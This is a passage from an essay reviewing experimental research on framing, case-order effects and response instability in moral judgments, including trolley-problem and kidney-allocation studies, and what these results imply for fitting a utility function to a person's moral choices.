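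The effect also varies a great deal between studies. McDonald and colleagues estimate the between-study variance at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.50, nearly all of them lie between −0.1 and 1.1. So wording changes the majority verdict in some scenarios and has no effect, or the opposite effect, in others.

McDonald and colleagues looked for the source of this variation. Results were similar for students and other adults, and for online and laboratory studies. The effect was d = 0.51 in scenarios that put lives at risk and 0.43 in those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. It was somewhat larger for the original disease problem (0.55) than for the other scenarios combined (0.46).

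Although many people took part, most of the measurements came from the disease problem or variations on it. The original problem accounted for 116, and versions with a different catastrophe or number of lives accounted for another 91. Only about 36 came from any other kind of scenario. We therefore know a lot about how wording changes choices between a safe rescue and a risky one, but much less about how it changes verdicts on lies, broken promises or unfair treatment.

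### Changing one word when money is at stake

Economists have found similar effects in games with real money, where participants have more reason to choose carefully than when they judge hypothetical disasters. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo ran six versions of the game that differed only in the labels for the actions. People were less likely to give when giving was labelled "boost" than when it was labelled "donate".

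Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, review this experiment along with several others:

- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that players were more likely to refuse a low offer when the option was to "reject the proposer's offer" than when it was to "decrease the proposer's payoff".
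- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Varda Liberman and colleagues found more cooperation when they called it the "community game" than when they called it the "Wall Street game".
- Capraro and David Rand had people choose between an equal division and one with a larger total. People leaned toward equality when the labels were "more fair" and "less fair", and toward the larger total when the labels were "less generous" and "more generous".

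These results are a problem for theories in which a player's utility depends only on how much money each person receives. Some of those theories give weight to other people's money or to equality, but in all of them the name of an action makes no difference. Capraro and colleagues conclude that a utility function must depend on the language that describes the options.

Changing a label might distract people from their moral views, or it might change those views. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, favour the second explanation. They report that Capraro and Vanzo could explain the differences in giving by differences in what participants personally thought was right. On this account, people who read "boost" followed their sense of right and wrong as much as those who read "donate", but the wording led them to different conclusions. A better model of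 selfishness or carelessness would therefore not remove the effect.

### What a group difference implies about individuals

Most of these studies gave each wording to a different group. In the meta-analysis, 86 of the articles compared groups and only 19 tested the same people under both wordings. Psychologists use separate, randomly chosen groups because someone who has just read that 200 people will be saved may notice that "400 will die" describes the same programme, and repeat their first answer to look consistent.

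But extraction concerns one person, and no participant in a group study answers both questions. Suppose 70 per cent of one group approve of an act under the first wording, 50 per cent of another group approve under the second, and the groups are large enough to ignore chance differences between them. The table shows three populations that would produce these results.

| Percentage of people who would | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
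|---|---|---|---|
| Approve under both wordings | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Approve only under the first | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Approve only under the second | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Condemn under both wordings | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| **Give different answers** | **20** | **40** | **80** |

For approval to fall from 70 to 50 per cent, at least 20 per cent of people must answer differently under the two wordings. The share could be higher, because people who switch from condemnation to approval offset people who switch the other way. If c per cent approve only under the second wording, then 20 + c per cent approve only under the first, and 20 + 2c per cent switch in total. Only 30 per cent condemn the act under the first wording, so c can't exceed 30 and the total can't exceed 80 per cent.

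The same reasoning applies to the disease problem. At least 50 per cent of people would have switched between the safe programme and the gamble with the other wording, and the figure could be as high as 94 per cent. This reasoning also makes a study that finds no difference less reassuring. If half of each group approve of pulling the lever, the wording may have changed nobody's answer or everybody's.

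Changing the wording can shift two groups' answers in opposite directions. Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich asked whether a person was morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among people without philosophical training, 19 per cent said yes when the person was "you" and 53 per cent when it was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figure fell from 36 per cent for "you" to 9 per cent for "Jim". In an equal mixture of the two groups, at least 30 per cent of people would answer differently if the wording changed. But the averages would be about 28 and 31 per cent, so an experimenter might conclude that the wording hardly mattered.

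### The dispute over reliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to challenge moral intuitionism, the theory that a person can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. He argues that a process can't be reliable if it gives opposite verdicts under equivalent descriptions, because at least one of the verdicts must be wrong. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and he concludes that in those circumstances we aren't justified in trusting them without independent confirmation. This doesn't mean that our moral beliefs are false, or that nothing could justify them.

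Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the argument depends on how often framing changes the verdict. Vision sometimes misleads us, but we don't need an argument to support everything we see. A moral intuition is unreliable only if the person would have been sufficiently likely to reach an inconsistent verdict under another frame.

Demaree-Cotton estimates how likely a judgment is to change with the framing by taking the difference between groups in each study. If 90 per cent approve under one frame and 20 per cent under the other, she concludes that 70 per cent of people would have changed their answer. Across 30 statistically significant effects, the difference averaged about 20 percentage points, so she puts the chance that a judgment would have stayed the same at about 80 per cent. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45 per cent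 probability of error was clearly too high. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 per cent reliability is probably good enough for an initial justification, although she admits her intuition about this isn't very strong.

Her estimate corresponds to Population 1. She assumes that a person who resisted one frame would not have switched under the other, so nobody moves against the trend. The assumption is reasonable for some frames, but the group data can't confirm it. In an average study of this kind, therefore, at most eighty per cent of judgments could have stayed the same under both frames, and the real share may be much smaller. McDonald and colleagues make the related criticism that a difference between groups is not the probability that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment.

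Demaree-Cotton's figure is also weak evidence about wording in particular, because most of the studies she uses changed the order of the cases. She leaves out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley study because, she argues, asking people what they would choose is different from asking what is morally right. McDonald and colleagues count the disease problem as a moral judgment because it concerns other people's lives. This disagreement matters less for extracting a utility function than for the debate about justification, since a utility function has to represent choices as well as moral judgments.

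Even if 20 per cent were the right figure, it could mean either that framing affects everyone's judgments a fifth of the time, or that it always affects the judgments of a fifth of people and never those of the rest. In the second case, an extraction might work well for most people and fail completely for the others. Demaree-Cotton expects the truth to lie somewhere between these two possibilities.

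She also considers that several frames may act on a judgment at once. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of changing the verdict, three frames would leave it unchanged only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). She knew of no experiment that had tested whether frames combine like this. But she points out that many of the experiments used strange dilemmas on which people have no settled view. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes, so judgments about cruelty or theft may be much more stable than judgments about trolley problems.

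Counting only reversed verdicts may miss some framing effects. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) that a frame can change how strongly someone holds an intuition even when it doesn't change which intuition they have. That alone would be a problem for a utility function, which has to record how much worse one act is than another. If a person thinks breaking a promise is slightly wrong under one description and terribly wrong under another, their verdict is the same both times, but no single number represents how wrong they think it is.

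The philosopher Joshua May argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) disputed his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* and argued that even effects of that size would be a problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no sign that philosophical expertise reduces these effects.

### Testing the same person under both wordings

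The direct way to find out how many people change their answers is to ask each person both questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that comparisons between groups can't give an accurate estimate of how much framing affects people, and they conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Demaree-Cotton could accept that conclusion and still deny that moral intuitions in general are unreliable, because it covers only some judgments.

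In the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, the studies that tested the same people twice had an average d of 0.67, and those that compared separate groups had an average of 0.50. These two figures aren't comparable because the first divides the average change by the standard deviation of individual changes, while the second uses the standard deviation of the answers themselves. Neither figure measures the share of people who reversed their verdict.

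In a larger and more recent experiment, *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Participants gave the two cases different ratings in 62 per cent of the pairs. This seems to contradict the claim that 80 per cent of judgments stay the same.

However, any difference in rating counted as an inconsistency, even a single point. Each person's five gaps added up to 5.16 points on average, out of a possible 25. Dividing that total by the number of inconsistent pairs gives an average gap of about 1.7 points in those pairs. Many of these participants may have called both acts wrong but rated one slightly worse, so the 62 per cent figure does not measure how many verdicts were reversed. The result fits Andow's point about strength better than the claim that most verdicts depend on the frame.

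Two other problems make the 62 per cent hard to interpret. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would hide some of the effect of the wording. But people also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some of the gaps would have appeared even if the two cases had been identical. To separate these influences, an experiment would have to repeat each wording as well as switch between them.

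The participants treated many of the gaps as mistakes. When they could answer again, they removed the gap completely in 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs, but in another 30 per cent it stayed the same size. They did better when the two cases appeared together on one screen. We shouldn't rely on people to find their own inconsistencies unaided, since Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, found in two experiments that people noticed inconsistencies more readily in somebody else's answers.

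Showing two acts together can also change which one seems worse. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants in total. When people rated the acts separately, they judged it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When they compared the acts side by side, the ranking reversed. In such a test, the ranking can change even if the descriptions stay the same.

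Sinnott-Armstrong is right that individuals, not only groups, give different answers to equivalent questions. But the studies don't show that rewording reverses most moral verdicts, and they provide very little evidence about the ordinary convictions that Demaree-Cotton expects to be stable.

### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

All of this assumes that both descriptions refer to the same option. Several critics, including the psychologist David Mandel, have argued that supposedly equivalent frames can give participants different information. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, but take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die, so at most 200 will live.

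Under these readings, A and C are different programmes. A saves 200 or more people, C saves 200 or fewer, and the gamble saves 200 on average. Somebody who cared only about the number of survivors would choose A over the gamble and the gamble over C, as the majorities did. A single utility function would fit both choices, and the supposed violation of extensionality would be a misunderstanding about the facts.

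The original text gives some reason to doubt this explanation, since participants are told to assume that the stated consequences are the "exact scientific estimate." But a reader could accept that the estimate was exact and still think it was incomplete. An experimenter could settle the matter by stating both numbers every time, or by asking participants afterward how many people they thought would survive. McDonald and colleagues say that the objection is controversial and needs to be examined case by case. They also point out that it affects how to interpret the effect they measured, but not the effect's size.

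Some frames clearly convey different information. Demaree-Cotton doubts that replacing "Jim" with "you" is morally irrelevant, because people know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. People who ask themselves whether they could shoot, and how it would affect them afterward, are considering facts that the story about Jim leaves out.

A speaker's choice of words can also be a clue to what the speaker thinks. An official who says that a programme will save 200 lives probably supports it, and one who says that 400 people will die under it probably doesn't. In ordinary conversation, it is sensible to give such clues some weight. In a study, experimenters choose the wording at random, so it isn't a clue to anyone's opinion, but participants have no way of knowing that.

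The objection is weaker for trolley cases, where participants knew how many people would live and die under either wording, and for the dictator game, where "boost" and "donate" lead to the same payments. The word "donate" might lead a player to infer a new fact, that the recipient is in need. It might instead simply remind the player that giving is generous, which would change the player's moral judgment of the same facts.

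The foreign-language effect is even harder to explain as a difference in information. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their own. A translation is supposed to preserve every fact, so a defender of the objection would have to say that readers missed something in the foreign version, such as how violent the act was.

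## Do the order of cases and irrelevant details change moral verdicts?

Researchers can keep the wording of a case the same and change what a person reads before it. If the person's verdict changes, a utility function that takes only the case as input can't reproduce the change.

In the standard experiment, two groups judge the same cases in opposite orders, and researchers compare the groups' judgments of each case. Many of these experiments use two trolley problems. In the switch case, pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a side track. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy person off a bridge into its path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but most people approve of pulling the lever and condemn pushing the person.

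### The footbridge case changes the switch case

Petrinovich and O'Neill tested order as well as wording in 1996. Participants rated their agreement with each act on a scale from −5 to +5. One set of cases included the switch case and two medical cases, in which a doctor could save five dying patients by giving a healthy person a fatal brain scan or by cutting out a healthy person's organs. The switch case received an average rating of 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed the medical cases, while the ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. In a second set, which contained only trolley problems, order changed the rating of the switch case but not that of the footbridge case.

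Petrinovich and O'Neill's own test found no significant order effect in the first set. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the data and noticed that order affected judgments only of the acts people approved of. They found the same pattern in a 2008 experiment by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues. There, 94 per cent of participants accepted pulling the lever when they judged it first, and 78 per cent when they had already judged the push. The share who accepted the push was 46 per cent in one order and 48 per cent in the other.

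In these earlier studies, people found pulling the lever less acceptable after seeing the footbridge case, but their average verdict stayed positive. Wiegmann and colleagues tried to reverse that verdict. They asked 50 people in Göttingen to judge five versions of a case in which a runaway train threatens three railway workers. Half began with the footbridge version and went through three intermediate versions to the switch version, with only a small change at each step. The other half judged the same versions in reverse order. The table shows the percentage who approved of each act, meaning they rated it at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

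| Case | Footbridge case last | Footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 24 | 20 |
| First intermediate case | 48 | 20 |
| Second intermediate case | 60 | 28 |
| Third intermediate case | 68 | 28 |
| Switch | 68 | 32 |

Most people approved of pulling the lever when the cases came in one order, and most condemned it when they came in the other. By the same reasoning as for the wording experiments, at least 36 per cent of people would give a different verdict if the order were switched. The groups were small, however, so the true difference between them could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percentage points.

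The reversal came about because most people who started with the push never changed their verdict, while those who started with the lever usually did so somewhere along the sequence. Of the 20 people who began by condemning the push, 17 still condemned the lever at the end. Of the 17 who began by approving of the lever, 11 had switched to disapproval by the time they reached the push. Wiegmann and colleagues think the small steps made the effect unusually strong because each case looked so much like the one before, but they didn't test this by comparing small steps with large ones.

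Order also affects verdicts on Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop case, in which the side track curves back toward the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the person on the side track and stops. Thomson used the case to question the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that more people accepted diverting the trolley in the loop case just after reading the switch case than just after reading one in which a moving platform carries a bystander into the trolley's path. They argue that this undermines the use of intuitions about the loop case as evidence. If researchers used the loop case to measure how much a person objects to using people as a means, the utility function they extracted would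 also depend on which case the person read first.

### Why the influence runs mostly one way

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, point out that a desire to be consistent doesn't explain the asymmetry. Someone who has just condemned killing one person to save several may feel committed to giving the same answer about the lever. But people who have approved of the lever should feel the same pressure to approve of the push, and most of them still don't approve of it.

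Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Someone who condemns the push may therefore settle on a rough principle, such as "You must not kill an innocent person", and then notice that it also forbids pulling the lever. Someone who approves of pulling the lever has less reason to form a principle to apply later. Lanteri and colleagues instead propose that the push provokes a strong emotion, which keeps verdicts on it steady and affects later reasoning about the lever. Neither experiment could test these explanations.

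Wiegmann and Waldmann propose that people transfer part of a causal model from one case to the next. In the switch case, pulling the lever causes the rescue and the death separately. If the trolley broke down just after turning onto the side track, nobody would die. A reader can therefore attend to the path from the lever to either the rescue or the death. In the footbridge case, the death is part of the path to the rescue, so a reader can't follow that path without noticing the death.

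Wiegmann and Waldmann compare the switch case to an ambiguous drawing in which most people see four prongs, unless they have just looked at a similar drawing that clearly has three. The footbridge case makes the path from the act to the death prominent, so people who read it first easily find the same path in the switch case. Reading the switch case first does not have a similar effect on the footbridge case, because there every path from the act to the rescue includes the death.

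Suppose three people are standing on the track, and a fourth is further along it. Pushing the three to safety would let the trolley run on and kill the fourth. The rescue leads to the death, so nobody can attend to the killing without also attending to the rescue. The theory therefore predicts that judging the footbridge case first will not make this rescue seem worse.

These explanations have different consequences for extraction. If the person has formed a new principle, their values may have changed. If they are attending to a different part of the same case, their values may be the same, but something interferes with how they apply them. If they only want to look consistent, the second answer may not express a moral judgment. All three would produce similar ratings, which is the identification problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

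### Professional philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts, despite their experience with such problems, about as much as those of academics from other fields and people outside universities. The study used trolley problems, cases of moral luck (such as drunk driving that happens to kill someone or happens to be harmless), and cases that contrast acting with failing to act (such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering them your own).

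In the trolley problems reported in Schwitzgebel (2015), 73 per cent of philosophers who saw a footbridge-type case first gave it and the switch case the same rating on a seven-point scale, compared with only 54 per cent of those who saw the switch case first.

Order also seemed to influence which principles philosophers accepted. Of those who saw the footbridge case first, 46 per cent later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the switch case first. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports a larger difference among philosophers with doctorates in ethics, of whom 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine when the order encouraged them to judge the two acts differently and 29 per cent when it encouraged them to judge the acts alike. He concludes that philosophical skill in such cases may consist mainly in choosing principles to justify verdicts that have the same causes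 as everyone else's.

If that is right, asking people for their principles wouldn't avoid the instability of their verdicts. But the evidence was mixed from the start. The order of cases affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect and of a principle about moral luck, but not of a principle about acts and omissions. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported a second experiment in 2015 that gave expertise a better chance to help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialized in ethics. Everyone judged the switch case and either the footbridge case or a version in which somebody pulls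 a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor onto the track.

Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Diverting the trolley averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so it went from slightly good to slightly bad. Judging the switch case first also changed ratings of the other acts, but by less. The push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 after the switch case, and the trapdoor's average fell from 4.8 to 4.3. A study with 50 participants could easily miss effects this small. Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory predicts no change to the push, so something else, perhaps a wish to be consistent, probably plays a part too.

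The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested several things that might have protected some of the philosophers:

- **Reflection.** Half of the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two acts equally (39 per cent against 54), but their order effects were no smaller.
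- **Familiarity and expertise.** Among the philosophers, 77 per cent already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, and 20 per cent claimed expertise in them. Neither group showed smaller effects than the rest.
- **Settled opinions.** The 40 per cent who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue before the experiment were just as susceptible as those who didn't.
- **Specialization in ethics.** Among ethics specialists, 26 per cent rated the two acts equally when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, so this doesn't show that specialists are worse, but they were clearly not immune.

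The same participants answered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths and 32 per cent when it mentioned lives saved, compared with 83 and 43 per cent of other academics. When participants then answered a second problem with the opposite wording, their choices were closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think this counts against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", because the same words should have been misread in the same way when they appeared in the second problem.

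The effect of order on principles did not reappear. This time, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when the switch case came first and 62 per cent when it came second. However, philosophers were more likely to say that it is morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way if they had seen the trapdoor case (32 per cent) than if they had seen the push case (22 per cent). Order affected philosophers' trolley verdicts in both experiments, but it is still unclear whether it affects their principles.

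### Shouldn't experts remember their answers?

The philosopher Regina Rini found the first result puzzling. Peter Singer has written for decades about whether a person may save a drowning child in front of them but give nothing to relieve distant poverty, so he wouldn't need to work out an answer if asked. Philosophers who know the trolley problems should likewise remember what they think, and the order of the cases shouldn't change what they remember. Rini suggested that some participants had never formed an opinion, or knew that their reactions varied.

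Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants in the second experiment whether their opinions were stable, partly in response to her. She replied that philosophers may be reluctant to describe their professional opinions as unstable, so their reports could be unreliable. Schwitzgebel accepts that the data are consistent with most philosophers being unaffected by order, and he doesn't expect people who have published several articles on trolley problems to change their verdicts. But he and Cushman haven't found the level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

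A remembered answer would make extraction easier in one way, because the person would give it every time. But they may have formed it years earlier, after a teacher presented the cases in a particular order, so even a stable answer could depend on order.

Philosophers who rely on intuitions about cases often argue that results from laypeople don't carry over to experts. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested this defence in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a large online study that compared ethicists with laypeople on five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, although they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. Training may therefore reduce some biases, but it doesn't reliably give a person one verdict for each case.

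### Adding an option

If a utility function fits someone's judgments, adding an option C cannot reverse their ranking of A and B, although C may rank above both. In 2020, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer reported that adding supposedly irrelevant options to a dilemma affected the judgments of both ethicists and laypeople.

Whether an added option is irrelevant can be controversial. In a 2008 article, Thomson considered a bystander who could do nothing, divert the trolley onto one workman or divert it onto himself. She argued that he may not sacrifice the workman when he could sacrifice himself, and she used this to question whether he may divert the trolley onto the workman even when he has no third option. In her view, then, the added option matters to how we judge the original two. Suppose someone ranks diverting the trolley onto the workman above doing nothing in the two-option case, but below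 it in the three-option case. This violates the requirement if the original options are the same in both cases, but not if "killing a man when I could have sacrificed myself" is a different act. As with Broome's point about context, distinguishing acts this way risks leaving the requirement empty.

### Disgust and smells

Some psychologists have claimed that feelings unrelated to a case can change people's verdicts on it. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust when they read a particular word. One of their stories was about Dan, a student representative who chooses discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of this literature, estimates that a disgusted reader had about a one in three chance of finding Dan morally suspect. One participant explained, "it just seems like he's up to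 something."

This effect has not held up well. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that incidental disgust had only a small average effect on moral judgment, and that the effect disappeared when they allowed for unpublished studies. Later attempts to repeat some of the best-known experiments also failed. A reliable effect of this kind would make extraction extremely difficult, because we would need to know a person's bodily state each time they answered a question.

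The research on philosophers calls for similar caution. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that Kevin Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stephen Stich found that a clean smell influenced philosophers about as much as other people, but in the opposite direction. Without a good explanation for the difference, it is reasonable to suspect chance. The evidence for order effects is much stronger, because several research groups have found them with similar cases and in a consistent direction.

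### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Wiegmann and colleagues propose counting a factor as irrelevant if virtually no philosopher thinks it matters morally. The order of cases easily counts as irrelevant by this test, but physical distance from a victim does not, because some respected philosophers argue that it matters. The test helps avoid hasty accusations of bias, though experts can agree and still be wrong. It also gives no answer when experts disagree, which is when someone extracting a utility function would most need one.

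In the 2015 experiment, people rated pushing the victim at 5.3 on average and dropping the victim through a trapdoor at 4.5, a gap nearly as large as the effect of order on the switch case. Both acts use the victim's body to stop the trolley, and the doctrine of double effect doesn't distinguish between them. Given the same data, someone who thinks physical contact is irrelevant will treat the gap as an error and remove it from the utility function, while someone who thinks that laying hands on a person is a further wrong will keep it.

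We might avoid some of these disputes by asking people which facts count for or against an act, rather than for an overall verdict. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake suggested that framing would not easily change such judgments. Whatever someone thinks of the push, it is hard to imagine them denying that killing an innocent person counts against it.

Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, ran a series of experiments on whether framing changes what people judge to be morally relevant. In the first two, describing the person acting as "you" or as somebody called Abigail made no detectable difference. He concludes from the whole series that the burden of proof is now on anyone who thinks framing distorts judgments of relevance. But about a quarter of participants in the first experiment did not agree that causing a death counted against the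 act. In the second, 204 people judged both a switch case and a footbridge case, and a fifth of them agreed in only one of the two that saving five lives counted in favour of acting.

Even perfectly stable answers to Andow's questions wouldn't produce a utility function, because we might learn from them which considerations to include, but not how much weight each one has. The toy program from earlier always counts both lives and promises, yet its choice reverses when their weights change.

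### Learning or distortion?

An order effect might mean that somebody has learned something. Reading the footbridge case could lead a person to realize that they object to killing an innocent person even to save several others, and they might then see that pulling the lever in the switch case also does this. Changing their verdict on the switch case would be reasonable. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood raised this objection to most studies of order effects in philosophy. They distinguish "updating effects", which appear when researchers ask for a verdict after each case, from genuine ordering effects, which remain when people answer only after seeing all the cases. When people answer after each case, the groups have different information when they judge the switch case, because only one has read the footbridge case.

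Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers were unlikely to learn anything from a short questionnaire that would justify changing their view of such familiar cases. This is a good reply, and the second experiment supports it, because the effect was no smaller among philosophers who already knew the problems. He also points out that participants judged the doctrine of double effect after seeing all the cases, so the effect of order on that judgment was a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's own definition. This point is weaker, because the second experiment did not reproduce the result.

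A better test would ask both groups to rate the switch case again after they had seen all the cases. In the Göttingen experiment, the software prevented people from changing their earlier ratings. Pulling the lever averaged 4.08 in the group that judged it first and 2.68 in the group that judged it last. If the footbridge case had taught people something, those who judged the lever first should lower their rating when asked again, and both groups should end up near 2.68. If the footbridge case had only distorted people's judgment for a while, those who judged the lever last should raise their rating, and both groups should end up near 4.08.

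The groups' verdicts might also continue to differ. This could mean that people were sticking to their first answers, or that the two orders had changed their values in different ways, as happened with the toy program. Retesting the same people several weeks later, with the cases in the opposite order, would help distinguish these explanations. If the new order reversed their verdicts, the earlier ones were probably temporary effects of presentation. If their verdicts stayed the same, we would have to rule out that they were just remembering their earlier answers before concluding that they had learned a reason or acquired a new value.

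New cases would provide further evidence of whether someone has learned a reason. Someone who has learned that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save others should apply the principle to an unfamiliar case with the same feature, such as a doctor who could save five patients by poisoning one, and should also recognize a case that lacks it. If they disapprove just as readily of a harmless act that happens to involve a trolley, they have only carried over a reaction from the first case.

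## How stable are one person's answers, and what do fitted models recover?

The simplest way to retest somebody is to ask the same question again. If their verdict changes a week later, the wording can't be the reason, but a utility function still has to assign each option one number. Response instability is the share of identical questions that a person answers differently on another occasion. It matters in practice because researchers who fit a utility function to somebody's moral judgments usually question that person only once.

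### Fitting weights to a person's choices

Elicitation means asking a person structured questions to fit a model of their preferences. Several recent studies have asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*) had participants choose between two patients described by five features: the years of life they would gain, their number of elderly dependents, their years on the waiting list, the hours they could work each week after the transplant, and their level of obesity.

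To turn these choices into a utility function, the researcher first writes each patient as a list of numbers, one for each feature. The model then gives each patient a utility, which is a weighted sum of the features:

U = (w₁ × life years) + (w₂ × dependents) + (w₃ × years waiting) + …

The weights belong to the person who is choosing. Each one is the amount of utility they attach to one more unit of a feature. Next, a logistic rule converts the difference between the two utilities into the probability of choosing patient A:

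P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as A's utility advantage grows. Finally, a computer searches for the weights that make the person's answers most probable. Statisticians call this way of modelling paired choices the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.1 to a year of life, 0.8 to a dependent and 0.2 to a year of waiting, and ignores the other two features. The table applies these invented weights to two pairs of patients from the study.

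| Pair | Patient A | Patient B | U(A), U(B) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 life years, 2 dependents, 5 years waiting | 5 life years, no dependents, 3 years waiting | 4.6, 1.1 | 97% |
| Hard | 10 life years, 1 dependent, 5 years waiting | 20 life years, no dependents, 3 years waiting | 2.8, 2.6 | 55% |

For this person, one dependent is worth eight years of life. Doubling all the weights would keep that ratio and every ranking of patients, but raise the probabilities to 99.9 and 60 per cent. The overall size of the weights therefore depends on how consistently somebody answers. A person who wavers will get smaller weights than one who doesn't, even if both care equally about the patients.

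Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that the model can also give weight to a patient's past misbehaviour, so it doesn't assume that the person is a utilitarian. It does assume that people's choices are partly random but favour the better option, which is the simple kind of error model that Christiano described.

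### Asking again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants used a seven-point scale, with "Neither" in the middle, to rate whether the character should do it, and rated the same cases again six to eight days later. Each participant saw the cases in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed, which made the cases harder to recognize.

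On average, 14 per cent of participants reversed their verdict, meaning that their rating crossed the midpoint. The share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas, and was 10 per cent for the footbridge case. People who reversed their verdict changed their rating by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so most of them had not just shifted slightly around the midpoint.

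Forty-nine per cent of all ratings changed by at least one point. Many of the inconsistent ratings in the earlier experiment with morally equivalent cases may therefore have been the same ordinary variation. But the two studies used different cases and scales, so we can't subtract one figure from the other.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found some evidence that people's answers to dilemmas about killing are not unusually unstable, even though these dilemmas set moral concerns against each other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, within the range earlier researchers had found for other moral questionnaires.

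Boerstler and colleagues repeated their questions many more times. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The patients' positions and the order of the features changed each time. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched that person's most frequent answer. Among the 52 people analysed in the larger study, stability averaged 99.0 per cent for the easy pair in the table and 86.4 per cent for the hard one. For the other repeated pairs, it was over 99 per cent when nearly everyone chose the same patient and 86 to 88 per cent when participants were divided. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

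Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the hard pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, since the easy pair and the hard pair both differed in all five features. Stability was more closely related to the gap between the scores that a person's own fitted weights gave the two patients. Among the pairs that divided participants, people were less stable when those scores were similar. However, Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, so someone who kept switching between two patients would tend to get weights that gave both patients nearly equal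 scores.

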